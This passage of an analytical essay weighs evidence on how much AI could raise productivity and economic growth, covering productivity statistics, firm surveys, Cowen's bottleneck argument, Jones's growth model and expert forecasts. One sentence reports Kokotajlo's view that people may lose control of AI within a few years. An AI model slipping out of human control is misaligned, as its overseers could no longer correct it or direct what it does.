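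Productivity statistics are also noisy. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports a rate of 1.8 percent for the fourth. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged, average annual productivity growth since late 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. This revision changed the average by almost as much as AI might plausibly have.

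There is no official estimate of how much of the rise is due to AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the strong quarter in 2025 to heavy business investment in AI, but investing in AI and using it affect productivity in different ways. A company that buys more chips gives its workers more capital, which raises output per hour whatever the chips are used for. Using AI to do the same work with less labour and capital would raise total factor productivity. The business cycle also affects productivity, since output per hour rises when companies hold back on hiring while sales keep growing.

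Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made one of the few estimates of how much the use of AI has contributed to productivity. They asked American workers how much time generative AI saved them, and calculated in 2025 that the savings could have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. Over the same period, productivity grew by about 1.9 percent more than it would have at its pre-pandemic trend. If the estimate is right, the use of AI accounts for up to two thirds of that excess, and investment, the business cycle and other factors account for the rest. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports, and the METR trial showed that such reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up work or slows it down. It also assumes that workers use the saved time productively.

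Executives report much smaller gains. In *Firm Data on AI*, published in early 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. An executive may not notice a gain of 1 percent, so the two surveys disagree less than they seem to. Both surveys predate the much stronger models of 2026.

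### Why the gains shrink

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between trials and national statistics. Suppose AI saves 20 percent of the time on tasks where people use it, people use it for a quarter of all cognitive work, and cognitive work earns a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume. The saving is then:

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 1.7 percent of GDP

If AI use spread evenly over three years, annual growth would be about 0.6 percentage points higher during those years and would then return to its old rate. Wider use or larger savings would raise the figure, so slow adoption is one explanation for small aggregate effects. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

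Measured gains can also lag behind adoption. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings that had been laid out around a single steam engine. Companies now retraining staff and rewriting procedures to use AI bear the costs immediately, but the benefits appear in the statistics only later. Measured productivity can even fall in the meantime.

AI can produce **unmeasured output**, which makes people better off without raising measured output per hour. GDP counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that gives good advice adds almost nothing to it. If an employee uses AI to finish a report by noon and spends the afternoon on private errands, the employer still records a full day's hours and the same output.

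The remaining explanation is bottlenecks, or "weak links" in growth theory. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for colleagues to review it, and a chemist with twice as many candidate drugs still waits for clinical trials. Faster adoption would not remove these delays, so this explanation has the most serious implications of the four for forecasts of explosive growth.

### Figures that would tell them apart

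If limited adoption is holding productivity back, the industries and companies that use AI most should already be pulling ahead, and the national average should follow as others catch up. If the cause is instead a long lag between adopting AI and benefiting from it, experience should matter more than use alone, so companies that reorganised in 2024 should outperform those that bought the same tools in 2026. Both explanations will look weak if neither the heaviest users nor the early reorganisers have gained a clear lead by about 2030.

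To find unmeasured output, statisticians would need direct counts, such as customers served or patients treated per paid hour. These counts should rise even where recorded productivity does not. Statisticians could also survey people about how much they would have to be paid to give up free AI services for a month.

If AI runs into bottlenecks, pay should rise for the work that AI cannot do, waiting times should lengthen at the stages that depend on that work, and spending on whatever AI makes cheap should shrink as a share of GDP. In research, discoveries would multiply while the number that reach the market stayed about the same.

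Total factor productivity could help separate the effects of using AI from the effects of investing in it. A boom in data centres raises output per hour mainly through capital, an effect that should fade when construction slows. If AI is changing how people work, total factor productivity should also rise, and keep rising after that. A productivity gain caused by the business cycle should disappear once companies start hiring again.

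Modest changes in the growth of output per hour will take a long time to confirm. If yearly growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its trend, distinguishing a lasting one-point rise from chance requires averaging nine years of data. A jump to 10 percent a year would be obvious almost immediately.

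## Whether the human evidence carries over to AI

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) uses the human evidence to argue that AI will raise growth only a little. He observes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and infers that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent instead of 2 is 22 percent larger after 40 years, though few people would notice the difference in any one year. Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself, but has doubts about the other inputs to production.

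### More intelligence, same bottlenecks

Like Charles Jones, Cowen expects scarce inputs to limit output as intelligence becomes plentiful. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Patel, Cowen guessed that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy, and that slow adopters there will take perhaps 30 years to change or disappear. Such sectors tend to take a growing share of spending as productivity rises elsewhere, which economists call cost disease. The slowest parts of the economy then have a larger effect on average growth.

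In Cowen's main example, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, but the US regulator approves drugs no faster than before. He still expects AI to shorten some drugs' path to patients from 20 years to 10. If companies start the same number of drugs each year, twice as many reach patients each year for a decade, and then the number returns to the old rate. Patients get ten years' worth of medicines early, which is a level effect. A lasting increase would require more clinical trials every year.

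Cowen anticipates the objection that we can learn little from human earnings about machines far more intelligent than any person. He responds with Kremer's O-ring model, arguing that once people are the weakest members of teams that include AI, most of the extra machine intelligence is wasted.

This answer fits poorly with Cowen's starting point, because widespread O-ring production with good sorting would make pay rise steeply with skill. A firm that sorted AI systems and people in the same way would also build all-AI teams wherever the law and the task allowed, which would remove the human weak link. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations that need no human collaborator. His conclusion depends on that exception staying small, and we cannot learn whether it will from data on human wages.

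The wage return is also a narrower measure than Cowen's question calls for, because it captures only how much more a slightly abler person earns and leaves out any invention that other people use for free. Cowen's guess of half a point is close to the 0.45 points that the Flynn effect would have added to growth if every IQ point had been worth its wage return and capital had adjusted. He doesn't derive his guess this way, but it amounts to expecting AI to add about as much to growth as another century of rising test scores would, if the score gains are taken at face value.

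### Two meanings of intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. It can mean an individual's cognitive ability or, more broadly, the ability to achieve goals, such as building a bridge or reaching the Moon. People who expect explosive growth tend to think the two are nearly the same. They see individual ability as the main bottleneck to progress, so they expect growth to become explosive once machines exceed human ability and start to improve themselves. People who expect past trends to continue think individual ability is one bottleneck among many, alongside instruments, factories, energy supplies and institutions.

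History gives the second view some support. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, so the enormous economic growth since then must have come mostly from accumulated tools and knowledge. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, yet growth in the richest countries has not sped up.

Both facts are weak evidence. The history of the brain shows that growth can happen without a rise in innate ability, but there has been no large rise to show what one would do. Older computers were superhuman at skills that cannot replace a researcher, and growth might take off only when machines can also plan, write software and judge results. That version of the first view is consistent with everything that has happened so far, so we cannot test it against the past.

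### Patel's challenges

Patel pointed out to Cowen that cost disease works through scarce labour. A barber's pay rises because the barber could work in a more productive industry, but AI could supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is only one instance of a general problem, and that other inputs would still run short.

One of those inputs is energy, which Cowen expects most countries to expand slowly. This limit is plausible, but an economy could grow a good deal before reaching it. An economy that builds power stations as fast as it can because AI makes electricity so valuable is already growing faster than usual. The bottleneck argument also rests on the assumption that the uses of intelligence are nearly exhausted. If people find new uses for intelligence as it gets cheaper, its value falls more slowly than Cowen supposes.

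Patel also asked what would happen if the world's population doubled. Cowen was not sure that growth would change noticeably, and said that Charles Jones's model relies far too much on population alone. But he agreed that a world with a tenth of today's population could not have reached today's level of output. To explain the difference, he compared economies to companies, which often collapse when they shrink but do not grow in proportion to the people they add.

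In Jones's model, the two men's positions are closer than they sound. With β at 3 and no duplicated research, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises technology growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, but after ten years it has fallen to 2.8 percent. A tenfold increase raises growth to 20 percent at first, but it falls to 6 percent after five years and 4 percent after ten. A single increase in the number of researchers, however large, therefore raises growth only temporarily. Lasting acceleration requires the number of researchers to keep growing faster, which human populations have not done for long but AI systems might.

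Patel's other example was China, which grew by around 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen answered that China started from an income of about $200 per person and is still only a middle-income country. He is right that this was catch-up growth, so it doesn't show how fast people can invent. But it is useful evidence about bottlenecks. Using techniques that already existed, builders, schools and officials in a very large country expanded its economy five times as fast as the United States usually grows. If AI supplied new techniques quickly enough, the rest of an economy could perhaps absorb them at a similar pace, though that would still be far below growth of 30 percent a year.

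### More minds as well as better ones

AI could raise the quality of cognitive labour by much more than the Flynn effect did, and it also raises the quantity. The useful human evidence on the effects of quantity is the growth in the number of researchers, and IQ data are of little use for this.

If ideas were getting harder to find, the extra researchers kept growth from slowing further, so additional AI researchers would matter too. But that record is a strong reason not to expect growth in proportion to their number.

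### Copies, speed and cost

Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to learn everything from the beginning. A company that has trained one AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. The company can also run the copies at faster than human speed, and their labour gets cheaper as computing does.

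No human population has ever grown the way the population of AI systems can. Trained émigrés come closest, because they too arrived ready to work. Their effect depended on whether the host country could absorb them without displacing others. Soviet mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts, whereas émigré chemists could patent inventions without taking anyone's place. AI systems are limited instead by the supply of chips, electricity and, in many fields, laboratories. Based on the émigré evidence, we should expect large gains where that supply can expand and disappointing gains where it cannot.

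Copies may also be less useful than the same number of different people, because they are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, discussed a related problem in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to a summary by 张 (Zhang), *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Schulman observed that models trained by reinforcement learning reuse the same story themes and character names. He also said that the many open models trained on the output of Anthropic's Claude all write like it.

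Models that write similar prose would not necessarily duplicate one another's research, but if they did, the human estimates would overstate how much copies contribute. When λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work in Jones's model, is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers provide only ten times as much useful effort. For a hundred copies of one system, λ could be even lower unless the company trains them differently or gives them different problems.

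### Beyond the human range

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so the scale means little beyond the range of human scores. On a normal curve, about one person in 77 billion would score 200. If each point up to 200 raised output by 1 percent, a worker with that score would produce 2.7 times as much as an average worker. No data support this calculation, so it is not evidence about AI in either direction.

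The best human evidence is the record of Mathematical Olympiad contestants, which suggests that the value of ability in research does not level off within the human range. Whether this continues beyond that range is a guess, though recent results in mathematics are encouraging. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

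Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI, since a correct proof needs no factory, customer or clinical trial. It also rewards the skills AI systems have. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel responds that they solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

Cowen also told Patel that very successful people are good at eight or nine things and outstanding at one, a combination much scarcer than a high IQ. The Swedish military data partly support him, since emotional stability, energy and teamwork had nearly as high a wage return as cognitive ability. Patel replied that AI systems will have the other traits too, since they work around the clock and can be as conscientious or as deferential as a task requires. If Patel is right, the human wage return to IQ alone understates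 the economic gain from more capable AI. It could overstate the gain if AI systems instead combine superhuman reasoning with poor judgement about what is worth doing.

### Labour that goes where the owner sends it

The gains from the Flynn effect went to clerks, farmers and nurses as well as scientists. Nobody could direct these gains towards research, and many able children never considered it. The owner of an AI system can assign all of its labour to research, which may be the most important reason the wage evidence does not carry over.

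The same amount of AI labour can have a trivial effect or a very large one, depending on which jobs it does. If AI added the equivalent of ten workers for every thousand people, spreading them evenly over all jobs would raise world output by perhaps 1.5 percent. Only one or two people in every thousand now do research, so if the added workers all did research, the research workforce would be six to eleven times as large.

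Human earnings therefore probably understate what AI could do in research. But companies will use AI labour where it earns most, and customer support may pay sooner than basic science. Even in research, output depends on more than the number of workers. Cowen gives the example of Renaissance Florence, which he says produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people in and around the city because so many things went well at once.

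### What stays human

The human evidence is most informative about the constraints that AI leaves in place. People will still write the regulations, own the land, approve the power stations and volunteer for clinical trials. Cowen points out that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. He also notes that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but not nearly as fast as its developers think.

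This evidence suggests that growth would be slower than models of full automation predict. But some of the delays came from a shortage of skilled people, which weakens the evidence. Factory owners who switched to electric motors needed engineers who understood them, and AI could supply that expertise immediately. Other delays would remain, since AI cannot shorten a five-year study of a drug's side effects to a month.

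It is harder to judge whether people will consent to the changes AI brings. Cowen expects opposition to grow once AI starts to change how the world looks, mostly from people who raised their children for a different kind of life. He calls this a coming fight and declines to predict who will win. Opposition could also come from within the field. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that people will probably lose control of AI within a few years unless the companies slow down substantially. People have delayed technologies they disliked before, but those technologies were not expected to give the governments that adopted them nearly as large an advantage over their rivals as AI is.

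### Forecasts of capability

The most dramatic recent forecasts are about AI surpassing human experts, not about GDP. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His reasons are the speed of progress in mathematics and signs that AI already accelerates AI research. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic makes progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of its own use of AI. He also argues that AI research suits machines better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value one new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, which persistent trial and error can find.

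*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of an industry that makes up only about 1 percent of the economy. Both points are consistent with AI's modest economic effects so far. Patel expects narrow progress in AI research to produce, within about a year, general progress as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

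Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than Kokotajlo does. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on November 27, puts Erdil's probability of one that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, though Erdil himself says 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo's figure is above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep improving itself for long on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

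In the September discussion, Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three or four years. He and the other guests, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, thought it credible that AI researchers would become ten times as productive within two years. When asked for the most likely reason if no superintelligence explosion had happened by 2036, Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark but still fail to cope with the real world. In that case, a correct forecast of AI's test results could still lead to a wrong forecast of economic growth.

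### Forecasts of output

The most detailed survey is reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its respondents were economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They forecast US growth in general, and then US growth if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives median forecasts, and adds computer scientists who answered a shorter version in February and early March 2026.

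| Group | Growth, 2025–29 (% a year) | Growth, 2045–49 | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Computer scientists | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Every group's median is far below 30 percent, even with rapid progress. But there is wide uncertainty around the medians. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the AI company staff and policy researchers expect growth of at least 10 percent a year by the late 2040s. The sample is also small and selective. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed a survey that took eight hours on average.

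Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reported the survey's results approvingly. The blog is partly Cowen's, and he had told Patel that he trusts AI experts about AI and economists about how technology spreads. The survey makes it possible to combine the two kinds of expertise. Economists told to assume rapid progress expect growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with 2.0 percent if progress is slow. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is three times Cowen's own guess of half a point.

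The economist Timothy Taylor reached a similar view to the survey's in an August 2026 post on his blog, Conversable Economist. He expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two, even if the technology advances rapidly. He follows Charles Jones's argument about weak links, and expects even the gains Jones calculates to take decades. Taylor adds that the larger benefit may be in health. Several extra decades of healthy life would be worth a great deal to people, but GDP would not include most of that value.

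Other forecasts show that people's expectations about AI capability do little to determine their expectations about economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to become powerful enough to kill everyone, thinks growth will stay at about 5 percent until it does. Karger and colleagues, who define explosive growth as growth significantly above recent trends, report that an earlier review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of it happening by 2100 at roughly even if AI can replace human labour broadly.

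### What the forecasters rely on

Of these forecasters, only Cowen argues explicitly from the return to IQ. He also cites the steadiness of past growth, and he takes ordinary interest rates and share prices as a sign that investors do not expect a rapid transformation. In the 2024 interview, Patel argued from the number of people and the scarcity of geniuses, but his 2026 forecast rests on the performance of AI systems. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about software. Taylor relies on the history of earlier technologies.

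The surveyed economists mostly gave similar historical reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some economists added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. A new estimate of what an IQ point is worth would therefore give most of these forecasters little reason to change their minds.

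The history of technology is probably a better guide than the Flynn effect, because inventions, like AI, change what people can do, not only how well they do it. But forecasters disagree about which parts of that history matter. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Metacast's transcript of an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, a speaker argues that extra horsepower was only part of the Industrial Revolution, which also changed farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. On that view, very intelligent AI is one of many changes that would together speed up growth, so growth might accelerate later than the technology arrives, but still by a large amount.

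Karger and colleagues also measured whether experts disagree more about AI or about its economic effects. In forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, disagreement among experts who assume the same rate of AI progress accounts for 26 percent of the total variance. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for less than 1 percent, and most of the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about economics. However, their rapid scenario describes 2030 and sets no upper limit. Two experts who both assume it may imagine very different machines in 2050, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics.
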